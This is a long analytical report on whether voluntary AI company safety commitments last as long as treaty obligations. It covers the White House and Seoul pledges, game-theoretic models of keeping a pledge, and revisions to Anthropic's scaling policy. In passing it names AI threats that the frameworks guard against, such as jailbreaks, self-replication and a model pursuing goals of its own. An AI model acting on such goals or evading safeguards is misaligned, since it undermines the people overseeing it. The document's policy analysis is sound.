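# How long voluntary AI company commitments last compared with binding treaty obligations

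## What companies promised and what a treaty binds

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law or contract requires a company to make or keep. A treaty obligation is a duty that a state owes other states under a binding international agreement in force for it. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, to governments at a summit in Seoul, and in their own policies. Several companies have since weakened their commitments. Some researchers have proposed treaties to limit AI development instead. One argument for a treaty is that it would be more durable. A commitment's durability is how long it keeps its original content while the party that made it continues to follow it.

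### The White House commitments

The Biden administration secured the first set of promises in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

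1. to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, using both staff and outside experts who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming);
2. to share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft and insiders;
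4. to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated audio and images;
6. to publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it fails and what it should not be used for;
7. to prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

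The companies said they "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A commitment that ended because a law replaced it would therefore have ended as planned. But the clause contains no date, no country and no procedure for deciding whether a new law is close enough. The European Union and California have since adopted rules on some of the same issues, and there is no way to tell from the wording whether those rules ended any of the eight commitments, or for which companies.

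The scope of the commitments also changed between versions. For the July signatories, promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied them to models more powerful overall than the signing company's own most advanced model. The change was presumably meant to cover companies that might never overtake OpenAI and would have promised very little under the July wording.

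Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House created no mechanism to monitor implementation of the commitments or inform the public about it. They also note that the later rescission of President Biden's executive order on AI did not undo the commitments, because the companies had made them separately.

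### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 went further. The British and South Korean governments announced them on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit with sixteen signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

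Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The company would use it to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it would stay within them. The strongest commitment in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the policy archive AGORA, is a pause pledge, a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), adding that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

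The companies that signed the Seoul pledge write the documents that determine how much it binds them. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government and others "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them. The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they publicly explain the changes and the reasons for them. A company that raises a threshold and publishes its reasons has therefore arguably kept the pledge, even if it can now sell a model that the old threshold would have stopped.

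By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, named six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Companies have continued to make such promises, and several endorsed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit in February 2026, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

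### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Most frameworks are sets of if-then rules in which the "if" is usually a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, set its "High" threshold for biology at the point where a model gives meaningful help to novices trying to create known biological threats. It promised not to deploy such a model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, it also promised safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model.

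METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks on nine elements. These include capability thresholds, security for model weights, limits on deployment, the timing of tests, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, oversight inside and outside the company, and a procedure for updating the policy. All twelve frameworks included an updating procedure, and nine included capability thresholds. Every Seoul signatory had promised to stop both development and deployment in the extreme case, but METR found conditions for halting deployment in only nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in only eight. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had both, and Cohere had neither. These counts describe the policies as of late 2025, and Anthropic, for one, rewrote its policy in February 2026.

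Some of these commitments are no longer purely voluntary, because California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. On a page updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the Californian law and other regulation, and a separate, older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls its "voluntary safety policy". The page still lists the Seoul commitments among those the company is working to meet.

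### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty obligation takes much longer to make than a voluntary commitment. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, is a helpful example because its rules extend to a private industry.

Governments began signing the convention in January 1993. Signing alone rarely obliges a state to carry out a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies the rules on treaties, a state that has signed but not yet joined only has to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join.

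A state ratifies a treaty by formally accepting it as binding, usually after domestic approval. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must consent. The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, more than four years after the United States signed it. A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, often once a set number of states have ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications and a further wait of 180 days, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, requires only five ratifications. Once a treaty is in force, each member is obliged to all the others to carry it out and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

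These obligations bind states, so a chemical manufacturer, which is not a party to the convention, cannot be in breach of it. The convention therefore requires each member to forbid people and firms on its territory to do what the member itself may not do, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. The US Congress did not pass its implementing act until October 1998, so for about eighteen months the United States owed other states declarations and inspections that no implementing statute yet required American chemical firms to provide.

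A treaty on AI would bind OpenAI or Google only through national law. The duty on the company could therefore fail in more ways: the state might stay out of the treaty, pass a weak statute, enforce it badly or withdraw. But the company could not change the duty by editing its own web page, as it can with a voluntary commitment.

A withdrawal clause in a treaty states how, and after what notice, a state may leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) sets out the default rules under the Vienna Convention. A state may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no provision on ending or leaving, a state generally may not withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances is grounds for leaving only if nobody foresaw it, the old circumstances were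 an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Finke thinks members of an AI treaty might meet this test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than they could. A company under pressure from a rival can revise a voluntary promise without meeting any test.

Notice periods are short by diplomatic standards. Finke proposes four months for an AI treaty, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. That would be shorter than most notice periods, falling at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 agreements that Finke cites.

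### Five ways a commitment can fail

A commitment can lose its force when someone rewrites its text, reinterprets it, breaches it, or withdraws from it or lets it lapse, or when technology makes it obsolete. Outsiders can see some of these changes far more easily than others, and which ones they can see differs between company commitments and treaties.

Rewriting is the failure of company commitments that outsiders can best observe, but only if they keep copies. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and found nine files that companies had replaced with changed text under the same label or web address. It also compared successive versions with the companies' own accounts of what they had changed. On a strict standard, the companies failed to identify 64% of the material changes. On a lenient standard, which gives credit for naming the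 commitment or the kind of commitment without saying how it changed, they failed to identify 30%. States seldom rewrite treaties, and an amendment needs the agreement of other parties and leaves a public record.

Reinterpretation changes what a commitment requires without changing its text. This is hard to see at a company, because the company decides internally whether a risk is "adequately mitigated" and no other party has standing to object. Reinterpreting a treaty does draw objections from the other parties to it. In 1985, the Reagan administration announced that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed far more testing of space-based defences than earlier administrations had accepted, which led to a long public dispute, including with the US Senate.

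Breaches of both company commitments and treaties are hard to observe. Wang and colleagues had to break the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score companies, because the wording gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. They relied on what companies had disclosed, so a zero could mean that a company had broken a promise or that it had kept the promise without disclosing it. How easily a treaty breach can be observed depends on verification. Inspectors visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

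Withdrawal from a treaty is easy to see because the state gives dated, formal notice and other governments react, although they may dispute whether the exit was valid, as with North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Companies have no equivalent procedure for leaving voluntary commitments. In March 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that the White House commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's transparency site. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, replied that the removal was unintentional and that Anthropic still followed the commitments. Because no register lists which companies remain committed, a deleted page proves little about whether a company has withdrawn.

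Technology outgrowing a commitment is the easiest failure to miss, because the text stays the same and everyone may be complying with it. Finke's proposed treaty would cap the computing power used to train a model, but Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under the cap through better data and algorithms. Such a treaty could restrain AI less each year even if no party breached it or withdrew. A company's threshold can weaken in the same way if its tests stop distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones. In both cases, noticing the failure takes technical judgement, and people will disagree about when it happened.

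### Hazard rates and survival analysis

Comparing durability in numbers requires the hazard rate, which is the chance that a commitment still standing ends within the next period, such as a year. If companies make 100 promises on the same day and 10 end in the first year, the hazard rate is 10%. If 9 of the remaining 90 end in the second year, the rate is still 10%. With a constant yearly hazard *h*, the share still standing after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. At 10% a year, about 73% of promises survive three years, and half have ended before the seventh year is over. At 30% a year, about 34% survive three years.

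Real records are harder to analyze because many commitments have not ended yet. Suppose four of ten pledges ended after one year and six are still in place after three. Averaging the four known lifetimes gives one year, which is too low because it ignores the six pledges that lasted longer. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, includes them. For each year of a commitment's life, it divides the number of commitments that ended by the number still in place when that year began. A pledge that has not ended counts only for the years it has been observed. In this example, this rate, the hazard, is 40% in the first year and zero in the next two.

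The method cannot correct for all the differences between company promises and treaties, and a few choices in applying it could determine the result. The oldest safety framework is little more than three years old, while many treaties have run for decades, so company promises can be compared only with the early years of treaties. The starting date also matters, because a treaty counted from entry into force has already passed through signature and ratification, where weaker agreements drop out, while a company's promise is counted from the day it is published.

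How long a commitment lasted depends on what counts as its end. By Zhu's count, Anthropic has published nine labelled versions of its policy. The policy as a whole has survived since 2023, but some of its clauses have not. A treaty can also end because something stronger replaces it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the example of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, whose rules passed into the 1994 agreement that set up the World Trade Organization. A White House commitment replaced by an equivalent law would be a similar case, and it would be wrong to count either as a failure.

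## Why theory expects binding duties to last longer, and where the argument fails

Most research on why states keep promises that no court can enforce compares treaties (hard law) with soft law, meaning agreements that governments write down and expect one another to follow without accepting a full legal duty. A company's voluntary commitment is softer still in one respect, because a company that publishes a safety framework usually gets no promise in return, while governments that sign an informal accord exchange promises. But most of the reasons for expecting a treaty to outlast an informal accord also apply to company promises, as do the objections.

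### What makes a treaty costly to abandon

Before a treaty binds a government, ratification takes time and political favours, so a government that only half intends to keep a promise has less reason to go through with it. Informal agreements skip this step. *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) lists avoiding ratification among the reasons governments choose them, along with speed, discretion and the freedom to modify or renounce the deal later. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) draws on databases of more than 3,000 nonbinding agreements made by the United States. Such agreements have traditionally been exempt from the domestic requirements that apply to binding ones, so most were never screened in this way.

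Theorists discuss damage to reputation more than any other penalty for breaking a commitment. In *The Design of International Agreements*, Guzman (2003) describes a state that makes a promise as pledging its reputation as a form of collateral. A state known for keeping its word can get more in return for its next promise, while partners offer less to a state that has broken its word or refuse to deal with it. Lipson thinks the treaty form exists to put more of a state's reputation at stake, because a treaty is a formal and visible pledge. Guzman likewise assumes that breaking a treaty harms a state more than breaking a soft-law agreement with the same content, but he does not test this.

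A withdrawal clause delays exit. During the notice period the departing state still has to comply, the other members can prepare a response, and a new government may reverse the decision. Domestic law gives more people a stake in the rules. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in a passage Guzman quotes, point out that an executive can use an international agreement to commit other parts of its own state, especially the legislature. Once there is an implementing statute, inspectors and licensing officials apply it as part of their jobs, and a later government that wants to free its companies from the rules has to repeal the statute as well as leave the treaty.

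### A repeated game between two rivals

A simple example from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, shows how these costs might work. Two AI companies each make a pause pledge. In every round, which could be one generation of models, each company keeps its pledge or breaks it. If both keep it, each earns 3. If only one breaks it, that company earns 5, because it sells a kind of model its rival is holding back, and the rival earns 0. If both break it, each earns 1.

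In a single round, each company does better by breaking the pledge, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the pledge, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival breaks it. Both companies therefore break the pledge and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repeating the game can change the result. Suppose each company keeps the pledge until the other breaks it, and a single breach ends cooperation for good (the "grim strategy"). Let δ be the weight a company puts on the next round compared with the present one. If δ is 0.8, earning 1 next round is worth 0.8 now. A company has a low δ if it is impatient, or if it expects the race to end soon and so may never reach the later rounds.

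A company that always keeps the pledge earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A company that breaks it now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the pledge is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The pledge can hold with no treaty or court if both companies value the next round at least half as much as this one.

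Suppose instead that the duty is binding, and a company that breaks it faces a one-time penalty of 1, either a fine or lost reputation. If it is the only one to break the duty, it then earns 4 in the first round. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ need only be at least 1/3. Some companies too impatient to keep a voluntary pledge would therefore keep a binding one, which is the core of the theoretical case for binding duties.

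With the same payoffs, burdensome approval screens out half-committed companies. Each company earns 1 a round with no agreement. A company that joins and immediately breaks the pledge gains 4 once. A company that joins and keeps the pledge gains 2 every round, worth 2/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ is 0.8. If the burden of joining equals 6, the first company stays out and the second joins. A company with a δ of 0.6 also stays out, even though it would have kept the pledge, because its gain is only 5.

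In the model, a notice period removes the gain from lawful exit. Suppose a company has to announce its exit one round ahead and keep the pledge until then. Its rival can leave at the same moment, so the company earns 3 and then 1 in every later round, which is worse than staying. The company may still be tempted to cheat in secret. If the rival needs two rounds to notice a breach, the cheating company earns 5 twice, and the lowest δ at which the voluntary pledge holds rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

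### What happens when the prize grows

Suppose AI becomes more profitable, and a company now earns 9 if it alone breaks the pledge. Without a penalty, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 9 − 8δ, so δ must be at least 0.75. A penalty of 1 lowers that minimum only to 5/7, or about 0.71. The penalty must be 4 to bring the minimum back to 0.5.

| Earned by breaking the pledge alone | One-time penalty | Lowest δ at which the pledge holds |
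|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 9 | none | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.50 |

A fixed penalty therefore has less effect as the stakes grow, even if every payoff grows in proportion. With payoffs ten times larger (30, 50 and 10), the pledge still needs a δ of 0.5 without a penalty, and a penalty of 1 lowers that only to about 0.49. Fines set at a fixed sum have this weakness, but loss of reputation may not, since a larger company or state has more future deals to lose.

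All these figures are probably too favourable, because they assume that a breach ends cooperation permanently. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, observe that the penalties in real treaties never come close to this. One explanation is that permanent punishment also hurts the punisher. They imagine oil producers who agree to limit output and to abandon the deal for good if anyone cheats. One state cheats, the resulting competition hurts them all, and the cheat then proposes a fresh start that would benefit everyone. If the members can foresee accepting such an offer, the original threat was never credible. In the game above, if cooperation resumes after two rounds of punishment, the lowest workable δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. If the punishment lasts one round, no company that discounts the future at all will keep the pledge.

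Downs and Jones also doubt that a broken promise damages a state's reputation as much as writers like Guzman suppose. In their analogy, if a teenager you have known for years botches your website, you would not let him teach your daughter programming, but you would still let him look after your house. They argue that other governments likewise trust a state less only in agreements that could become harder to keep for similar reasons, and that the state values no more than the one it broke. A state that left an AI treaty might find it harder to join another technology agreement but lose little in trade talks. Something similar probably applies to companies, since a customer who wants a good coding tool may not care that its maker has weakened a pause pledge.

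### What a competitor clause does in the same game

Some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals do not apply similar ones. With two companies, the clause puts the grim strategy in writing. An unconditional pledge would work worse, because the rival could break its own pledge in every round, earn 5 each time, and have no reason to stop, whatever the value of δ. States attach similar conditions to their promises. Lipson describes how the Reagan administration said it would not undercut SALT II, an arms treaty the United States had never ratified, if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint.

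If the clause covers any rival and a third company never made the pledge, the clause's condition is met on the first day. Two companies that would have kept their promises to each other are then free to drop them.

It also matters who decides whether a rival's safeguards are "similar". Suppose that in each round there is a 10% chance that one company wrongly concludes the other has slipped. The lowest workable δ rises only from 0.5 to about 0.56. But the pledge now has a hazard rate of 10% a round even if neither company means to break it, so it is more likely than not to have ended by the end of the seventh round. A company can also invoke the clause in bad faith and avoid any penalty for breaches, because relaxing safeguards under the clause is not a breach.

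In the model in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001), escape clauses make trade agreements more durable and easier to reach. The clauses let countries temporarily depart from their obligations when domestic pressure is unusually high, but only if they accept a penalty they negotiated beforehand.

The two-company game shows why the fee for skipping a round should be neither too low nor too high. Suppose a company with a δ of 0.6 normally faces a prize of 5 for breaking its pledge, but one day the prize is unexpectedly 9. Keeping the pledge is worth 7.5 to the company and breaking it is worth 10.5, so it breaks the pledge and cooperation ends. If the company could instead skip a single round for a fee of 2.5 and then return, skipping the unusual round would be worth 11, more than breaking the pledge for good. Skipping an ordinary round would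 be worth 7, less than keeping the pledge. With a fee below 2, the company would skip every round, and with a fee above 3, it would break the pledge when the prize is 9. A competitor clause that a company can invoke for free is well below this range.

### Whether treaties last because they require little

States comply with most treaties most of the time, usually without much enforcement. One school of scholars concluded that enforcement hardly matters, and that states break treaties mainly because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the capacity to comply or because circumstances change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that this record reflects selection, because states choose which treaties to make and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect members to keep violating. The paper compares relying on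 this record to judging an orchestra by its wrong notes, since an orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may still play cleanly if it has switched to easier music.

They think what matters is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model of two countries that would each set tariffs of 100% without a treaty, the gain from cheating rises faster with depth than the gain from cooperating does. Two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The game between AI companies has the same property. If a company that broke the pledge alone earned 3.2 instead of 5, the pledge would hold at a δ of only 0.09, so a shallow promise can last for decades even between parties who barely care about the future.

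Downs and colleagues' evidence from real treaties is suggestive but not decisive. They note that the SALT I interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, members also made retaliation against violators much more automatic. But the treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic nuclear arsenals were deep and had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the cuts may have been shallower than they looked. That may be right, but the theory is hard to refute because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so a critic can call almost any successful treaty shallow.

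Their most useful case for AI is probably oil pollution, because the treaty rules had to change the behaviour of private firms. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit or more. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. One day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine, and compliance became almost perfect. The discharge limits and the equipment rule were both in treaties, so legal force alone cannot explain why compliance improved once violations became easy to see and expensive.

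Selection also affects which promises become treaties. Guzman gives an example in which two states each earn 5 if both comply and nothing if both cheat. They comply half the time, so each expects 2.5. If they added a tribunal, a violator would also lose 2 in reputation. With the tribunal, each state would expect 2.2 if compliance rose to 60% and 2.9 if it rose to 70%, so the states would benefit only if compliance rose above about 64%. The penalty is a net loss for the states because the other state gains nothing from it, unlike damages paid under a private contract. Guzman applies the same reasoning to the choice between a treaty and soft law: the more likely states think a violation is, the less attractive a treaty becomes.

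It is hard to infer from survival records whether legal force makes promises last longer. If governments reserve treaties for promises they already expect to keep, treaties will outlast informal agreements even if legal force adds nothing. Turning a fragile AI promise into a treaty might then leave it about as fragile as before.

Deeper agreements may also have to include fewer states. Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of committed states could agree to stricter rules and enforce them, which might explain why many deep agreements have few members, though they say they do not know whether the trade-off is real. A strict AI treaty among a few states would leave out any other country able to build advanced models, and that country could gain an advantage while members hold back. Including every country risks what *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes as a drift towards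 "lowest common denominator" terms, set by the most reluctant states.

### When flexibility keeps a promise alive

Many treaties are designed to be flexible, so it would be a mistake to contrast rigid treaties with flexible company promises. In the random sample used by Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, the typical agreement has a limited duration. More than 80% of the economic agreements have a termination date, as do just over half of the environmental ones. About 70% of all agreements in the sample allow withdrawal, and 19% have escape clauses. Only 13 agreements, around 6%, have no termination date, escape clause or withdrawal provision.

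Koremenos had explained the end dates earlier, in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005). States may refuse to commit if they think events could change what an agreement is worth to them, and a limited duration insures them against this. Uncertainty is probably not the whole explanation. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing institutions and laws also influence how long states make their agreements. But if Koremenos is right, an AI treaty that members renew every few years could outlast a permanent one that they abandon after the first surprise. Regular renewal could also give members repeated opportunities to leave without embarrassment.

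The case for flexibility is stronger than usual in AI because tests and thresholds can go out of date quickly. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher (2026) reports that the policy writer Dean Ball has argued that the technology moves too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. Gallagher agrees that policymakers probably should not write the technical standards, but objects to companies writing the standards that will apply to them.

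Guzman is sceptical that a need for flexibility justifies soft law. Each party wants freedom for itself and firm promises from everyone else, and giving everyone that freedom makes the agreement less valuable to each of them. Negotiators who want flexibility can also write it into a treaty, through short notice periods or easy amendment. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler procedure for technical changes to its annexes than for amendments to the treaty itself. Building flexibility into a treaty seems like a good answer for tests and thresholds. A promise to stop if the risks cannot be controlled does not become outdated when someone invents a better test, so the speed of AI progress is a weaker reason for letting companies revise that promise on their own.

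### The prediction that companies would drop their policies

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that voluntary scaling policies, the kind of safety framework Anthropic had just published, could create urgency about protective measures and make a pause more likely if those measures were not ready in time. He did not think they could replace regulation.

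Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht were much more pessimistic. In *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (July 2024), they predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that training a leading model takes enormous sums of money, and that the investors and suppliers of computing power who provide it expect a return. A company that holds back a finished model for safety reasons risks losing that support to a less cautious rival. In terms of the game, the gain from breaking the pledge keeps growing and there is no penalty. They also doubted that public pressure could replace a penalty. Meta had published no such policy, and they saw no sign that this had hurt its business.

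Gallagher thinks events have proved Hermle and Leicht right, mainly because Anthropic dropped its central promise to pause from its policy in February 2026. Their prediction looks right about that promise but less accurate for the policies as a whole, since companies have mostly rewritten their frameworks and kept them in place. Meta is also a weaker example than it seemed, because it had signed the Seoul commitments two months before Hermle and Leicht wrote and later published its own framework. Governments could evidently persuade a reluctant company to make a promise, though getting it to keep one is harder.

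A dropped pledge can also have more than one explanation. Investors may have made the potential gains too large to give up, as Hermle and Leicht expected, or the company may have been willing to hold back only if its rivals did too. A treaty that covered every rival would address the second problem even with modest penalties, but it would do much less about the first unless the penalties grew with the industry.

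### Numbers that theory cannot supply

The model depends on quantities that nobody has measured for AI. For example, states may be no more patient than companies. Governments change at elections, and a new one may care little about agreements its predecessor valued, while a company's founders may stay in charge for decades.

States may also have more to gain from a breach. A company that breaks a pause pledge gains sales, whereas a state that breaks an AI treaty might also gain a military advantage. Suppose a breach is worth 5 to a company under a voluntary pledge with no penalty, and 9 to a state under a treaty, before a penalty of 1. The pledge needs a δ of at least 0.5 to hold and the treaty needs at least 0.71, so the treaty would be less durable even though it is binding.

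Survival records alone cannot show whether legal force makes promises last longer, because treaties would also outlast company promises if states ratified only the ones that were easy to keep. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing similarly demanding promises, preferably binding and non-binding ones about the same problem.

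## How company safety frameworks were rewritten, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest safety framework, so it gives the longest record of how a company changes its own promises. Anthropic dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023 and lists eight later versions, ending with version 3.4 in July 2026. The first three revisions took 20 months, and the next five came within a five-month period in 2026. Most of those five were small, and some made the policy stricter, so counting versions is a poor way to measure durability, and following individual clauses is more useful.

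### How an emergency exception became a competitor clause

In version 1.0, Anthropic grouped models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces how an exception to the pledge grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help with the defence.

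Version 2.0, published in October 2024, changed this exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. This applied even if the other developer was not a bad actor or close to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic said that in such a case it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. Several companies were building advanced models, and only one had to lack equivalent protection at a threshold for the condition to be met.

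Anthropic did little to draw attention to the wider exception. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has eleven headed entries for version 2.0, none of which mentions it. The introduction to those entries describes the update as more flexible "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. This was accurate about the pledge's wording, but anyone who read only the log would not have learned that the pledge had become easier to set aside. Zhu found similar omissions across the industry.

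Many of the changes in the log also gave Anthropic more discretion. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards under version 1.0, but only further tests and faster preparation under version 2.0. The company dropped some fixed rules for testing, such as keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. It removed a promise to protect its existing models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late.

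Other changes in version 2.0 made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research. It began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. It also introduced written reports on capabilities and safeguards, along with internal critique and advice from outside experts. The competitor clause was probably still the most important change.

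### Two small revisions in spring 2025

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework, from March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also dropped a promise, made in version 1.0, to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company developed models at the level below. Anthropic now promised only to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, because it had found that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat levels. That may well be true, but the change replaced a deadline that outsiders could check with a review whose timing the company decides.

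Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and changed a footnote about ASL-3 security, the standard that protects model weights against theft. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees controlled by a capable foreign state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called the revision minor. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that theft was less likely to lead to this than a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. It also reasoned that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights.

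This reasoning is plausible, but the timing is awkward because Anthropic narrowed the requirement just before it first had to meet it, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards later the same month.

### The end of the pause pledge

The pledge's wording stayed the same through all of these revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both open by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks below acceptable levels.

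Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces it with a three-column table that lists capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold whatever its rivals do, and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Much of what used to be a promise is now in the third column, and Anthropic writes of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

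The difference is clearest in security. For models that could help create new kinds of biological weapons, the recommendation in the industry column is protection roughly equal to Security Level 4, a RAND Corporation standard meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. In its own column, Anthropic promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3, which it already had. Williams and Freund note that the older versions called the stricter standard the "ASL-4 security standard", reserved it for higher tiers, and presented it as something Anthropic itself would do.

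The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. The older policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. This document had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but added that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold, leaving the next one up, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, as the only threshold for automated research.

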